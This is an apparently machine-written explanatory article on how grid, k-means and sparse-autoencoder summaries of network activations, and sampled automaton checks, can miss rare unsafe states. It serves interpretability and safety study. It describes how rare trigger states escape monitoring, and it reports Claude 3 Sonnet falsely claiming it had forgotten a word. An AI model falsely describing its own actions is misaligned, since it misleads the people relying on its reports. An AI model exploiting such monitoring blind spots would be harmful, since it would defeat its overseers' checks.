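# Do Discrete Summaries of Neural Network Activations Lose Rare and Unsafe States?

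## How activations are turned into discrete units, and what it means to lose a state

Discretization means replacing a neural network's continuous internal activity with a limited set of units that a person can list, count and label. The vector of numbers that one layer computes for one position in the input is called an *activation*. In a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one symbol at a time and carries a memory forward, this vector is also called the *hidden state*. A person can learn little from reading a thousand decimals, but a unit such as "cluster 12" or "unit 4,071, which responds to mentions of bridges" gives them something they can check.

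In the 1990s, researchers divided the hidden states of small recurrent networks into discrete units to recover *automata*, machines with finitely many states and fixed rules for moving between them as symbols come in. For today's language models, the usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, which describes each activation as a mixture of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), treats both as parts of one history. Both methods discard detail to make networks easier to interpret. The worry is that a summary fitted to a network's usual activity might have no unit for a rare internal state in which the network behaves badly.

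Suppose a network that handles refund requests behaves as intended on 99,999 of 100,000 inputs. The remaining input contains an unusual string, and the network approves a refund it should refuse. For simplicity, suppose also that each activation has three numbers and that we record one activation per input. An ordinary request gives (0.6, 0.4, 0.2). The request with the unusual string gives (0.6, 0.4, 0.45), and the difference in the third number causes later layers to approve the refund.

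### Grids, clusters and dictionaries

The oldest method, according to *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020), is a grid that divides each of the *d* dimensions into *q* equal intervals, making $q^d$ cells. Each cell is an *abstract state* that stands for all the activations inside it. *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) gives the triple (0.6, 0.4, 0.2) as an example. With a single cut at 0.5 in each dimension, it becomes (1, 0, 0). So does (0.6, 0.4, 0.45), which means the refund error can no longer be distinguished from the ordinary case. Four intervals per dimension would separate the two, but would require 64 cells instead of 8.

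The number of cells grows quickly with the number of hidden values. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) point out in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* that the original grid work used networks with 8 hidden values. Splitting each value into two intervals gives 256 cells for a network of that size, but would give about 10<sup>30</sup> for one with 100 hidden values.

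A grid's cell boundaries are fixed regardless of the data, so whether a state gets its own cell depends on its position, not on how often it occurs. The classic way of building an automaton from the grid doesn't depend on frequency either. It starts from the network's initial hidden state, feeds in every possible symbol, records which cells the resulting activations land in, and repeats from there. A single visit is enough to add a cell to the automaton. The first activation to land in a cell also determines that cell's outgoing transitions and classification, so if an ordinary and an unusual activation share a cell, the automaton treats both according to whichever arrived first.

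*k-means clustering* puts the units where the data are. The analyst picks a number *k*, and the algorithm looks for *k* centres that make the total squared distance from each activation to its nearest centre as small as it can:

$$\sum_n \min_{j \le k} \lVert \mathbf{x}_n - \mathbf{c}_j \rVert^2$$

K-means alternates between assigning each activation to its nearest centre and moving each centre to the mean of the activations assigned to it. Suppose that the refund network also receives greetings, with activations near (0.1, 0.9, 0.1), and that *k* is 2. One centre ends up among the requests and the other among the greetings. The odd activation lies 0.25 from the request centre and about 0.79 from the greeting centre, so it is grouped with the requests. A third centre could represent the odd activation separately, but it might not, because common activations count most in the total that the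 algorithm minimizes.

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) drops the rule of one unit per activation. It is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few dictionary entries. Each entry belongs to one learned unit, a *latent*, and the number of latents is the SAE's *width*. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, fitted SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from the company Anthropic. Their encoder computes how strongly latent *i* fires on an activation **x**:

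$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{W}^{\mathrm{enc}}_{i} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b^{\mathrm{enc}}_i\right)$$

ReLU turns negative values into zero, so a latent either fires with some positive strength or stays silent. The decoder then adds up the entries of the latents that fired:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}^{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\, \mathbf{W}^{\mathrm{dec}}_{i}$$

Training adjusts all the weights to minimize the average of a squared error plus a sparsity penalty:

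$$\lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\, \lVert \mathbf{W}^{\mathrm{dec}}_{i} \rVert$$

The first term rewards accuracy, and the second penalizes each latent that fires in proportion to how strongly it fires, with λ scaling the penalty. The firing strength is multiplied by the length of the latent's dictionary entry because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking every firing strength and lengthening the entries to match, leaving the rebuilt activation unchanged. TopK variants drop the penalty and keep only the *k* largest latents for each activation, setting the rest to zero. Barez and colleagues report that values of *k* between 32 and 150 are common.

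A toy SAE for the refund network has one latent. Its dictionary entry is (0.8, 0.6, 0), its encoder uses the same direction with a bias of −0.02, and its decoder bias is (0, 0, 0.2). The latent fires at 0.70 on both the ordinary request and the odd one, so the decoder returns (0.56, 0.42, 0.20) for both. That is close to the ordinary request's activation. For the odd request, the *reconstruction error*, **x** − **x̂**, is (0.04, −0.02, 0.25), and the whole difference between the right decision and the wrong one is in the third component.

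Real SAEs are far larger. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1 million to about 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token (a word or piece of a word), and the rebuilt activations accounted for at least 65% of the variance, leaving up to 35% in the error. They call their latents "features". Here, a *feature* is a direction in activation space that the network itself uses to represent something, and a latent may or may not match one.

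### Four ways to lose a state

Automata theory has an exact test for when two activations can share a unit without loss. Two beginnings of a string are equivalent if every possible continuation leads to the same verdict after either of them, and an automaton can merge equivalent beginnings without changing any verdict. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* warns that a coarse grid can merge beginnings that are not equivalent. By the same test, other summaries lose a state when they give one description to two activations from which the network goes on to behave differently.

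In the simplest case, **merging**, the rare activation lands in a common neighbour's cell or cluster. Wang and colleagues describe two hidden clusters that move to different successors on the same input symbol. If *k* is too small and the two become one, the merged cluster appears to go sometimes to one successor and sometimes to the other, although the network is deterministic. An analyst could read that inconsistency as a sign that the summary is too coarse. Weiss and colleagues object that neither the grid nor k-means has a built-in way to detect it, since both fix the partition before rule extraction begins.

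**Pruning** deletes some of the transitions that the summary first recorded. For each cluster and symbol, Wang and colleagues count the transitions to every successor and keep only the most frequent. A deterministic automaton needs some such rule because it allows only one successor. In the refund network after a merge, 99,999 transitions from the merged cluster lead to the proper decision and one leads to the wrong refund. Pruning removes that one, so the finished automaton shows no sign of the error. Pruning can also make a rare state unreachable even when it has its own cluster. This happens when an ordinary symbol leads there only occasionally, because the more common successor is kept instead. A transition on a distinctive symbol survives if the rare state is that symbol's only successor.

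SAE training can leave a rare state **without a latent**. The SAE still reconstructs the rare activation, using latents that serve common ones. Sometimes the reconstruction is fairly accurate, even though the state is spread over a dozen latents that all mean something else and no single latent identifies it.

Finally, a state can stay **in the reconstruction error**. This often happens when the state has no latent of its own, but it can also happen when it has one. Suppose the toy SAE has a second latent with the entry (0, 0, 1), which fires at 0.25 on the odd request and at zero otherwise, so the odd state has its own latent. A TopK version with *k* = 1 keeps the 0.70 and sets the 0.25 to zero, which leaves the state in the error.

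How much of this loss can be undone depends on what was saved. Pruning is the easiest to reverse because it requires only the table of transition counts. Undoing a merge requires the activations, or the inputs and the same network to recompute them. Cluster labels are not enough, because the odd request has the same label, "cluster 1", as the others. Recovering a missing latent also requires the activations, so that another SAE can be fitted to them. The error can be recovered by subtracting the rebuilt activation from the original. The original is exactly the sum of the rebuilt activation and the error, so keeping both preserves all the information. *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025) uses this identity. It trains a second SAE on the errors that the first one makes on text from a chosen domain, and adds the two outputs together.

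But someone had to choose the domain. About ten of the million activations saved from the refund network are odd. An analyst with labels for them could try a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that reads one property directly from activations, but an analyst who doesn't know they exist has no reason to look. If the saved sample has only 50,000 inputs, there is a 61% chance that it contains no odd requests, in which case refitting can't recover the state.

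### Rare in which data?

A frequency such as "one input in 100,000" is incomplete unless we say which inputs were counted. A state can be rare in the data used to fit the summary, in the data used to train the network, or in the inputs the network receives in use. Its frequency can differ by any amount between these.

Templeton and colleagues fitted their SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet to data that contained no conversations marked "Human:" and "Assistant:", although the model had been fine-tuned on that format and constantly received it in use. Several latents nevertheless fired across a wide variety of prompts in the format, including one that, after fitting on ordinary text, responded to dialogue and the notion of an assistant. Latents also responded to images, which the fitting data lacked entirely. The frequency of a feature in the fitting data therefore matters directly, while the frequency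 of any one kind of input matters only indirectly, because a feature can occur in many kinds of input. A feature that occurs only in the missing format would be common in use but absent from the fitting data.

The refund network shows the opposite gap. Its odd string may be rare in training and among honest customers, but a fraudster who discovers it will type it every time. The state then occurs in all of that user's requests, while the summary fitted last year remains unchanged. An analyst can also shift the frequencies by fitting the summary to a sample with many suspicious requests, which makes the state common in that sample but rare everywhere else.

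Writers on SAEs often don't need the distinction, because they fit the SAE to the same kind of general text that trained the network. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) calls this the usual practice and warns that the SAE can miss concepts that are rare in that text. The first two frequencies are then the same, but the third can still differ.

### Two separate claims

The concern that discrete summaries hide unsafe states rests on two claims. The first is that the summaries lose rare states. This claim is about the summary method, so researchers can test it on states unrelated to safety. For instance, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used synthetic data with known features and found that SAEs recovered almost only the most frequent ones. The second claim is that unsafe states are rare. This depends on the network and the people who use it, so no study of clustering or dictionaries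 can establish it.

A state can be rare or unsafe without being both. A network may have thousands of rare states for obscure place names, and losing them would endanger nobody. A network may also misbehave often. Templeton and colleagues found a simple prompt to which Claude 3 Sonnet reliably gave a false answer by default. When asked to forget a word, it said it had done so, although its architecture does not allow this. A latent for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before the reply. When they forced this latent to twice its maximum value, the model revealed the word and explained that it could not forget. This is only one prompt, but the bad behaviour was not rare in this case, and the summary did not lose it.

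The second claim also depends on what counts as an unsafe state. Text about deceit is common in novels and news, so a latent for the topic of deceit is unsurprising. Templeton and colleagues caution that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. Actually lying could be far rarer than knowing about lies, so a dictionary could cover the topic of deceit well without having a latent for the act of lying.

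The worrying case is a state that is both unsafe and rare enough for a discrete summary to lose. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes this case for circuits, the sets of internal parts that together produce a behaviour. An account that explains average behaviour may miss a pathway that only adversarial or unusual prompts activate. This worry depends on two claims, that discrete summaries lose rare states and that unsafe states are rare, and "rare" has to mean the same thing in both. People who say that unsafe states are rare usually mean that they seldom occur in use, but a clustering or an SAE responds to how often a state appears in the data used to fit it.

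## Why fitting to average error favours common states

K-means and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) both minimize an average over the fitting data. A state that makes up a share *p* of that data adds *p* times its own error to the average, so even a large error on a very rare state barely changes it. How rare a state must be before it is lost depends on the method. K-means has a break-even frequency that can be calculated, but the SAE loss has none, and SAEs miss rare features for other reasons.

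### What a rare group is worth to k-means

Suppose a clustering already has a centre for every common kind of activation, and the analyst increases *k* by one. The new centre can go to a rare group, or it can split a common cluster in two. The k-means objective favours whichever option lowers the total squared distance more. The comparison below uses only this objective and a standard fact about the bell curve, and does not come from a published paper.

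Let the rare group make up a share *p* of the activations and sit, tightly packed, at distance *D* from the nearest common centre. Each of its activations costs about *D*² until the group has its own centre and almost nothing afterwards, so the new centre lowers the average by about *pD*². (The exact saving is slightly smaller, because the rare group had already pulled the common centre a little towards itself.)

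Let the common cluster make up a share *w*, with its activations following a bell curve of standard deviation σ in every direction. The best split is a cut through the middle. The mean of each half lies σ√(2/π) from the old centre, and moving a centre there lowers the average squared distance within the cluster by the square of that shift, about 0.64σ². Splitting the cluster therefore saves *w*(2/π)σ² overall, and the rare group gets the new centre only if

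$$p > \frac{2}{\pi}\, w \left(\frac{\sigma}{D}\right)^2$$

For a common cluster with 20% of the data, σ = 1 and *D* = 10, the break-even share is about 0.13%, or one activation in 785. A group rarer than that gets no centre, even though it lies ten standard deviations from its nearest neighbour and would be obvious on a plot.

The refund network does worse because its odd state is close to the ordinary one. Suppose that half its traffic is refund requests and that their activations have a standard deviation of 0.05 in each direction. The odd state lies 0.25, or five standard deviations, from the ordinary one, so odd requests would have to make up about 1.3% of the traffic to get their own centre, but they make up only 0.001%.

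Under this formula, a group twice as far away needs only a quarter of the share, so k-means can find a rare state if the network represents it very differently from everything else. But the size of an internal difference doesn't necessarily reflect how serious its effects are.

Li and Cao (2026), in *The Condition-Number Principle for Prototype Clustering*, prove a related result for two clusters. They assume that every point lies within a radius *R* of its own cluster's centre and that the two centres are a distance Δ apart. If the smaller cluster has a share *c* of the points, the best k-means solution with two centres is certain to recover both clusters when

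$$\frac{\Delta}{R} > 2 + \frac{2}{\sqrt{c}}$$

For a state with a share of one in 100,000, the required separation is about 634 radii. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and because it covers the least favourable arrangement of points, particular data may need much less. However, Li and Cao construct examples in which the required separation does grow in proportion to 1/√*c*, as does the break-even formula above.

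They also consider plain distance instead of squared distance, for points on a line. The condition then becomes Δ/*R* > 2 + 1/*c*, so for the same rare state Δ must exceed about 100,000 radii. Squaring makes k-means sensitive to outliers, and this sensitivity gives rare groups some chance of getting their own cluster.

K-means tends to produce clusters of similar size, which clustering researchers call the *uniform effect*. *Hearing Lips in Noise* (2023), a speech-recognition paper, credits the observation to Xiong and colleagues in 2006 and describes how the centre of a small cluster gradually moves into the region of a large one. *Clustering* (2018) points out that k-means may also split a dense cloud of points and group distant points with one of the pieces.

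The obvious remedy is to add more centres. Each split divides a group into two halves with half the weight, so splitting one of those halves reduces the error by at best about half as much, and the break-even share falls at least as fast as the number of centres rises. *Clustering of imbalanced high-dimensional media data* (2017) illustrates this with three groups of very unequal size. With *k* = 3, k-means misses the two small groups. With *k* = 6, it finds both and cuts the large group into four. A network whose ordinary activity varies widely could need thousands of centres, and someone would then have to recognize the one interesting cluster among thousands of fragments of ordinary activity.

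Another remedy is to give points in small clusters more weight. According to *Imbalanced Data Clustering using Equilibrium K-Means* (2024), this also increases the influence of outliers and makes the result sensitive to noise. This seems hard to avoid, because the objective treats a few unusual activations the same way whether they reflect a real state or noise.

Implementation also matters, because some programs move clusters that appear useless during a run. *Small Is Not Dead* (2026) compares two rules for choosing which clusters to move, one based on how many points they hold and the other on distance. On KDD Cup 99, a set of network-connection records, with 4,096 clusters, the distance rule cut the mean error of the worst-fitted 0.1% of points from 14,200 to 2,480. Cluster sizes were about equally uneven under both rules. On census data, the distance rule lowered this error only from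 102 to 99.1, so the benefit depends heavily on the data.

### An SAE can afford a rare latent

A latent adds nothing to the loss on inputs where it is inactive, which changes the calculation. Suppose a feature adds a vector of length *m* to the activation at a share *p* of input positions, called its *firing frequency*. Suppose also that the feature is isolated, meaning that no existing latent's dictionary entry overlaps with it. The derivation is again elementary and follows from the loss in the previous section.

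Without a latent, the SAE incurs a squared error of *m*² each time the feature occurs. With a latent whose entry has length 1 and points in the right direction, firing at strength *f*, the cost is

$$(m - f)^2 + \lambda f$$

This is smallest at *f* = *m* − λ/2, where it equals λ*m* − λ²/4. Subtracting that from *m*² and averaging over all positions gives the saving from the latent:

$$p\left(m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2 \qquad \text{if } m > \frac{\lambda}{2}$$

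The saving is positive for every *p* above zero, so an isolated feature can't be too rare for a latent, though it can be too weak for one if *m* is below λ/2. In the refund network, *m* is 0.25. With λ = 0.1, a latent for the odd state would fire at 0.20, leave 0.05 in the reconstruction error, and lower the average loss by 0.0000004. With λ = 0.6, the average loss would be lower without the latent even if half the requests were odd.

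TopK SAEs have no λ, but each latent that fires takes the place of another. If the displaced latent would have fired at strength *s*, and the two entries don't overlap, keeping the rare one reduces average error by *p*(*m*² − *s*²). Error therefore falls only if the rare feature is stronger than the weakest latent that would otherwise fire, and frequency again affects only the size of the reduction.

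So the loss alone doesn't exclude rare features, but a saving of 0.0000004 is very small, and an SAE has a fixed number of latents.

### Competition for a limited width

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat SAE training as a problem of allocating latents to features. In the simplest version of their model, every feature is either on or off, all features have the same size, and one latent can represent each feature perfectly. An SAE with *N* latents then does best by covering the *N* most frequent features, so widening it adds features in decreasing order of frequency. They note that this agrees with measurements by Templeton and colleagues in Claude 3 Sonnet, where SAEs covered concepts roughly in order of frequency.

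If features differ in size, the saving formula suggests a different order, in which latents go first to the features with the largest values of *p*(*m* − λ/2)². When λ is small, a feature three times as large as another can be about nine times rarer and still give the same saving.

A wider SAE may not help as much as this suggests. Some features may have a continuous range of values, such as a position on a circle, which one latent can't represent exactly. Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on points from a circle and found that the loss kept falling as dozens of latents divided the circle into ever smaller arcs. If such a feature is common, adding another latent for it can reduce the loss more than adding the first latent for a rare feature. In one simulation, only the most frequent feature had this property, and the frequency of the *i*-th feature was proportional to *i*<sup>−1.5</sup>.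 A simulated SAE with 100 million latents represented only 3 million features, because almost all the other latents went to the most frequent one.

They don't know whether real SAEs behave like this. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, the SAEs soon stopped dividing up the shape, and the loss levelled off. If real features are more like that, common features won't use up the latents.

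Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, offer a guarantee for common features. They assume that activations really are sparse sums of a fixed set of features, and that the dictionary has *m* entries, fewer than there are features (this *m* is a count, unrelated to feature size). They also assume that its loss is within a constant factor of the best possible. Let *T*(*m*) be the combined frequency of all features outside the *m* most common. Then the dictionary recovers every feature whose frequency satisfies

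$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

for some constant *C*. The reason is fairly simple. A dictionary with entries for the *m* most common features would have an error of the order of *T*(*m*), so a dictionary that missed a much more common feature couldn't be close to the best.

The guarantee is weak for moderately common features and absent for the rarest. If frequencies fall as 1/*i*², the number of features it covers grows with √*m*, so making an SAE 100 times as wide extends the guarantee to only about ten times as many features. Peng and colleagues found that simulated dictionaries recovered far more features than this, and they don't think the bound is tight. But a feature outside the *m* most common is part of *T*(*m*), so the theorem doesn't cover it. The theorem also requires that each feature sometimes occur without each of the others, since no dictionary can separate two features that always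 appear together.

In their experiments on two text-embedding models, which turn a text into a vector, the number of broad features stayed about the same as SAEs got wider, and the additional latents covered a longer tail of specific features. Increasing *k* in k-means instead made all the clusters smaller. Extra width in an SAE thus seems to go to rarer features more directly than extra centres do in k-means.

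### Rare features take longer to learn

Even with a latent to spare, training has to find the feature's direction. Each step adjusts the dictionary entries according to the *gradient*, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes. A feature contributes to the gradient only when it occurs. If it occurs at a share *p* of positions, its average contribution scales with *p*. For one isolated feature with known firing strengths, the error in its dictionary entry shrinks as

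$$e(t) = e(0)\, \exp(-\eta\, p\, t)$$

where *t* is training time and η is the learning rate. A feature that fires at 0.01% of positions therefore takes a thousand times as long to reach a given accuracy as one that fires at 10%. A run of fixed length creates a soft frequency threshold: if η*pt* is still far below 1 at the end, the entry has hardly moved from its random starting point.

Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, prove the general version for many features at once. Under ordinary gradient descent, the slowest direction in the dictionary takes at least as many times longer than the fastest as the most frequent feature is more frequent than the least. If the *i*-th of *K* features has a frequency proportional to *i*<sup>−α</sup>, that ratio is at least

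$$K^{\alpha}$$

With 16,384 features and α = 0.5, the slowest direction takes at least 128 times as long. With α = 1, which is close to how word frequencies fall off in ordinary text, it takes at least 16,384 times as long. These are lower bounds because features that tend to fire together can widen the gap.

Most SAEs are trained with Adam, an optimizer that divides each weight's update by a running estimate of its usual gradient size. Rare features have smaller gradients, so Adam partly makes up for their rarity, but Vafaii and colleagues show that a gap of at least *K*<sup>α/2</sup> remains. For *K* = 16,384 features, that is about 11 when α = 0.5 and 128 when α = 1. By the same reasoning, the ratio between a feature present in half the refund network's inputs and the odd state is 50,000 under ordinary gradient descent and about 220 under Adam.

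Both bounds describe a simplified form of training. The main theorem holds one batch of data and its inferred firing strengths fixed while the dictionary changes. The bound for Adam assumes that the true firing strengths are known and that Adam's estimate stays at the value it would have at the solution. In practice, an SAE learns its dictionary while also learning when each latent should fire, and a latent that doesn't yet match its feature may fire for the wrong inputs. The bounds therefore explain why rare features lag, but can't be used to predict when a particular SAE will learn one.

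Rare features also appear unevenly across training batches. In the refund network, 98% of batches of 2,048 activations would contain no odd request. The SAE would learn about that state only from the occasional batch that did, and the average gradient doesn't show this unevenness.

The delay comes from the training rule, so a different rule can remove it. Vafaii and colleagues use a *natural gradient*, which rescales each update by how much it would change the probabilities the model assigns to data. In their setting, this cancels the effect of firing frequency, so every direction in the dictionary converges at the same rate. The exact result requires the model's expected firing statistics to match those in the batch, and a weaker version allows them to differ somewhat. On synthetic data, an SAE they built on this rule recovered rare features better than standard SAEs, though it also differed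 in how it infers which features are present.

The natural gradient can't help with a state that never appears in the training data.

### States that the sample never contains

If a state has a share *p* of the population and the analyst draws *n* activations independently, the chance of missing it altogether is

$$(1 - p)^n \approx e^{-pn}$$

Setting the probability of missing the state to 5% gives *n* ≈ 3/*p*. For the odd refund request, the analyst needs about 300,000 activations to be 95% certain of including at least one.

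A single example is rarely enough to be useful. To be 95% certain of getting at least ten, the analyst needs about 15.7/*p* activations, or 1.57 million for a state with a share of one in 100,000. The analyst also needs more activations if there are many rare states and missing any of them would matter. With 1,000 states that each have a share of one in 100,000, a sample of 300,000 would miss about 50 of them on average. Catching all 1,000 with 95% certainty takes roughly a million activations.

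These figures assume independent draws, but language model activations aren't independent. If the state depends on what kind of document the model is reading, a million tokens from 1,000 long documents are closer to 1,000 independent draws than to a million. Sample sizes quoted in tokens can therefore make coverage look much better than it is.

By the same formula, an analyst who has examined *n* independent cases and found no misbehaviour can be 95% confident that its frequency is below about 3/*n*, but can't conclude that it is zero. Formal guarantees for extracted automata use the same reasoning.

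### Guarantees that hold only on average

Some methods extract an automaton without looking at activations, treating the network as a black box that accepts or rejects strings. The best known is Dana Angluin's L\* algorithm. It tests whether the network accepts particular strings, builds an automaton that fits the results, and then checks whether the two are equivalent. If the check finds a string that one accepts and the other rejects, L\* uses it to improve the automaton.

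An exact check of whether the automaton is equivalent to the network would show whether the automaton had missed anything. Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020), in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, prove that no algorithm can do this in general for recurrent language models with ReLU units. They also prove that no algorithm can always decide whether such a network gives a probability above a chosen threshold to any string in a set that an automaton describes. Many safety questions take this form. Their proofs allow strings of any length and numbers of unlimited precision. Equivalence can be checked if the strings are limited to a finite set, but this still takes an extremely large amount of computation in the worst case.

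Researchers therefore test the automaton on random strings. Mayr, Yovine and Visca (2021), in *Property Checking with Interpretable Error Characterization for Recurrent Neural Networks*, use the *probably approximately correct* (PAC) framework. Strings come from a distribution 𝒟. If the automaton passes, then with confidence at least 1 − δ,

$$P_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\text{network and automaton disagree on } x\right] \le \varepsilon$$

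The *i*-th proposed automaton has to agree with the network on every one of

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(i \ln 2 - \ln \delta\right)$$

random strings. An automaton that is wrong on more than a share ε of strings passes *n* tests with a probability below (1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup>, the same expression as before. The *i* ln 2 is there because each new proposal is another chance to pass by luck. For an error of at most 0.1% with 95% confidence, the first automaton has to pass about 3,700 tests and the tenth about 9,900.

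The guarantee limits how often the automaton is wrong, but not which strings it gets wrong. Mayr and colleagues prove that any set of strings on which the automaton and the network disagree has a probability of at most ε, so the automaton may be wrong about every string in a set rarer than ε. They also consider verifying a safety property on the automaton. Even if the automaton never violates the property, the network may still do so with a probability of up to ε. An automaton for the refund network could pass at ε = 0.1%, show no improper refunds, and still miss all the odd requests, because they are a hundred times rarer than the permitted error.

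An analyst can choose a smaller ε. If ε is one in a million, the first test takes about 3.7 million strings, which is feasible for a small network. The total disagreement would then be at most a tenth of the frequency of odd requests, so the automaton would have to handle at least 90% of those requests correctly. This works if the analyst has some idea of how rare the dangerous behaviour might be, and if 𝒟 produces it at all.

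A string that could realistically occur in use may have almost no chance of being drawn from 𝒟. *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors* (2026) uses the same sample-size formula and assumes uniform sampling over its inputs, which are trees. For comparison, if each letter in a string were equally likely, a particular ten-letter trigger at a fixed position would have a probability of about 7 in 10<sup>15</sup>, so a test of any practical size would almost certainly miss it. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* uses a reference language model as a source of strings, which should make them more like real text but wouldn't make a nonsense trigger any more likely.

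Networks that do well on realistic data can also misclassify random strings. *Regular Inference over Recurrent Neural Networks* (Mayr, 2019) reports that this can happen even with networks that have 100% accuracy on very large test sets.

It follows from the definition that if no string is more than *r* times as likely in use as under 𝒟, the error in use is at most *r*ε. A modest change in the traffic therefore does little harm. But a fraudster who sends the unusual refund request every time makes it 100,000 times as common. With ε = 0.1%, the bound on the error becomes 100, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

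Limiting the size of the automaton can also leave out rare behaviour. L\* may never finish on a recurrent network, because some networks have no equivalent automaton. Mayr and colleagues therefore use a version that stops when the automaton reaches a set number of states. If the last test finds a string on which the automaton and the network disagree, the algorithm returns that string with the automaton instead of adding a state. An analyst who keeps only the automaton loses a rare behaviour that the test had already found.

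These bounds all concern random strings, but a search doesn't have to be random. *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) describes a method that builds an automaton step by step, looks for strings on which the automaton would violate a given property, and tries them on the network. In the paper's experiments, this found misclassified inputs faster than either random sampling or extracting a complete automaton and then checking it. It often found whole families of bad inputs, because a loop in the automaton represents a pattern that can repeat any number of times. The method requires a precise definition of a violation, which is easier to write for a formal language than for a chatbot's behaviour.

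## Extracting automata from small networks whose correct rules are known

Bounds on average disagreement allow an automaton to miss rare behaviour, but they don't show that extracted automata do so. This is easiest to check in a small recurrent network trained to recognize an artificial language, because the researcher knows the correct automaton in advance. The usual benchmark is the Tomita grammars, seven rules for strings of 0s and 1s. Grammar 4, for example, accepts any string that doesn't contain three 0s in a row. The network reads a string one symbol at a time and then accepts or rejects it. A correct automaton needs only a few states.

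### The classic procedure

Lee Giles and several colleagues developed the grid method in the early 1990s. Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, then asked how good the extracted rules were. Most later work follows the same steps:

1. Run the trained network on many strings and record its hidden state after every symbol.
2. Divide the hidden states into units, with a grid or with clustering.
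3. For each unit and each input symbol, record which unit comes next, and mark the units in which the network accepts.
4. Minimize the automaton by merging any states that no continuation of the string could tell apart.

Omlin and Giles found that the extracted automaton depends on *q*, the number of intervals per dimension. Several values of *q* can give automata that classify every training string correctly but disagree about other strings. Omlin and Giles preferred the smallest *q* whose automaton fits the training data. However, a smaller *q* merges more activations, and only the training strings are used to check those merges, so behaviour that doesn't appear in them has no influence on the choice of *q*.

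Minimization by itself is safe for rare states, because it never changes the automaton's verdict on any string. Wang and colleagues use it on the clusters from k-means. They argue that when *k* exceeds the number of true states, the extra clusters contain only outliers, and minimization removes these clusters as redundant. That is harmless if the outliers behave like the rest of their state. A small cluster from which the network behaved differently would survive, provided that the table from step 3 recorded the difference.

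### Kolen's objection

Kolen argued in *Fool's Gold* (1994) that an extracted machine may reflect the observer's choices more than the network's workings. Part of the argument is that hidden states that start close together can drift apart. Kolen built a network with three hidden values that outputs A or B depending on the sign of the first, and started it from 1,000 hidden states inside a ball of radius 0.01. After 17 steps, some gave A and others gave B. After 50, they had spread over the whole region the network visits. A cell containing the ball would seem to lead to several successors at random, even though every point followed a fixed rule, and using smaller cells would only delay this.

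This argument applies to common activations as well as rare ones, because two activations can be nearly identical when the analyst clusters them and still lead to different behaviour later.

The other part of the argument is that the choice of partition can change how powerful a description the same system needs. Kolen imagines a white dot on a spinning bicycle wheel and an observer who notes at regular intervals whether the dot is on the right or the left. Each turn produces a run of r's and then a run of l's of about the same length. To describe what wheels of every speed can produce, a machine has to keep count of the r's, and no finite automaton can do that for runs of any length. A more powerful kind of description, a *context-free grammar*, can. But if the observer divides the circle into three zones, the same wheels produce three matching runs, and a context-free grammar is no longer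 enough.

Kolen grants that engineers can ignore these problems if they only want an automaton and will discard the network. But the problems do matter when the automaton is extracted to judge a network that will stay in use.

In reply, Wang and colleagues trained ten networks on each Tomita grammar, each from a different random starting state, and ran k-means with *k* from 3 to 15, which made 130 extractions per grammar. On average, 75% of these gave an automaton with no errors on the test set, ranging from 50% for grammar 3 to 100% for grammar 1. Results were poor and variable mainly when *k* was below 8, and with larger *k* the starting state hardly mattered. This answers only part of the objection, because they varied the starting states but didn't measure whether nearby hidden states later diverged, and the observer still chose *k*, the setting that mattered most.

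Some networks form their own clusters. In *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages* (2020), adding noise to the hidden values during training was enough to produce compact clusters, and each symbol moved the network from one cluster to exactly one other. The noise probably makes training less likely to produce a network like Kolen's, in which tiny differences grow.

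van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, watched such clusters form without any added noise. They trained a network to report whether the number of 1s so far was odd, and extracted an automaton after every pass through the training data. Their extraction rule treats two hidden states as the same only if they lie within a very small distance of each other, regardless of how often either occurs. The automaton first grew into a tree with a separate state for every string. Then states began to merge. All 103,460 pairs that merged agreed on the output for every possible continuation, and minimizing the final automaton gave the correct two-state machine.

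So Kolen's objection is weaker for recurrent networks that have really learned a finite rule. It remains unresolved for networks that haven't, and perhaps for transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. When van Rossem and Saxe trained a small transformer on modular subtraction, they saw merging in its attention patterns but no clear merging in its hidden activations.

### Keeping only the frequent transitions

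The rule of keeping only the most frequent successor dates back at least to 1998, when Schellhammer, Diederich and colleagues used it in *Knowledge Extraction and Recurrent Neural Networks*. They also measured the loss from further pruning. They took 106 sentences from a primary-school reader, replaced each word with one of ten categories such as noun or verb, and trained a network to predict the next category. Clustering the network's hidden states into ten units produced an automaton with 45 transitions. They then deleted every transition that had occurred about five times or fewer, which left 23.

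The automaton had no transition for 10.3% of the steps in the text, up from 1.7%, but its accuracy fell only from 53% to 52%. When a transition was missing, the automaton jumped to a fixed "rescue" state and predicted a noun, the most common category, which was often right.

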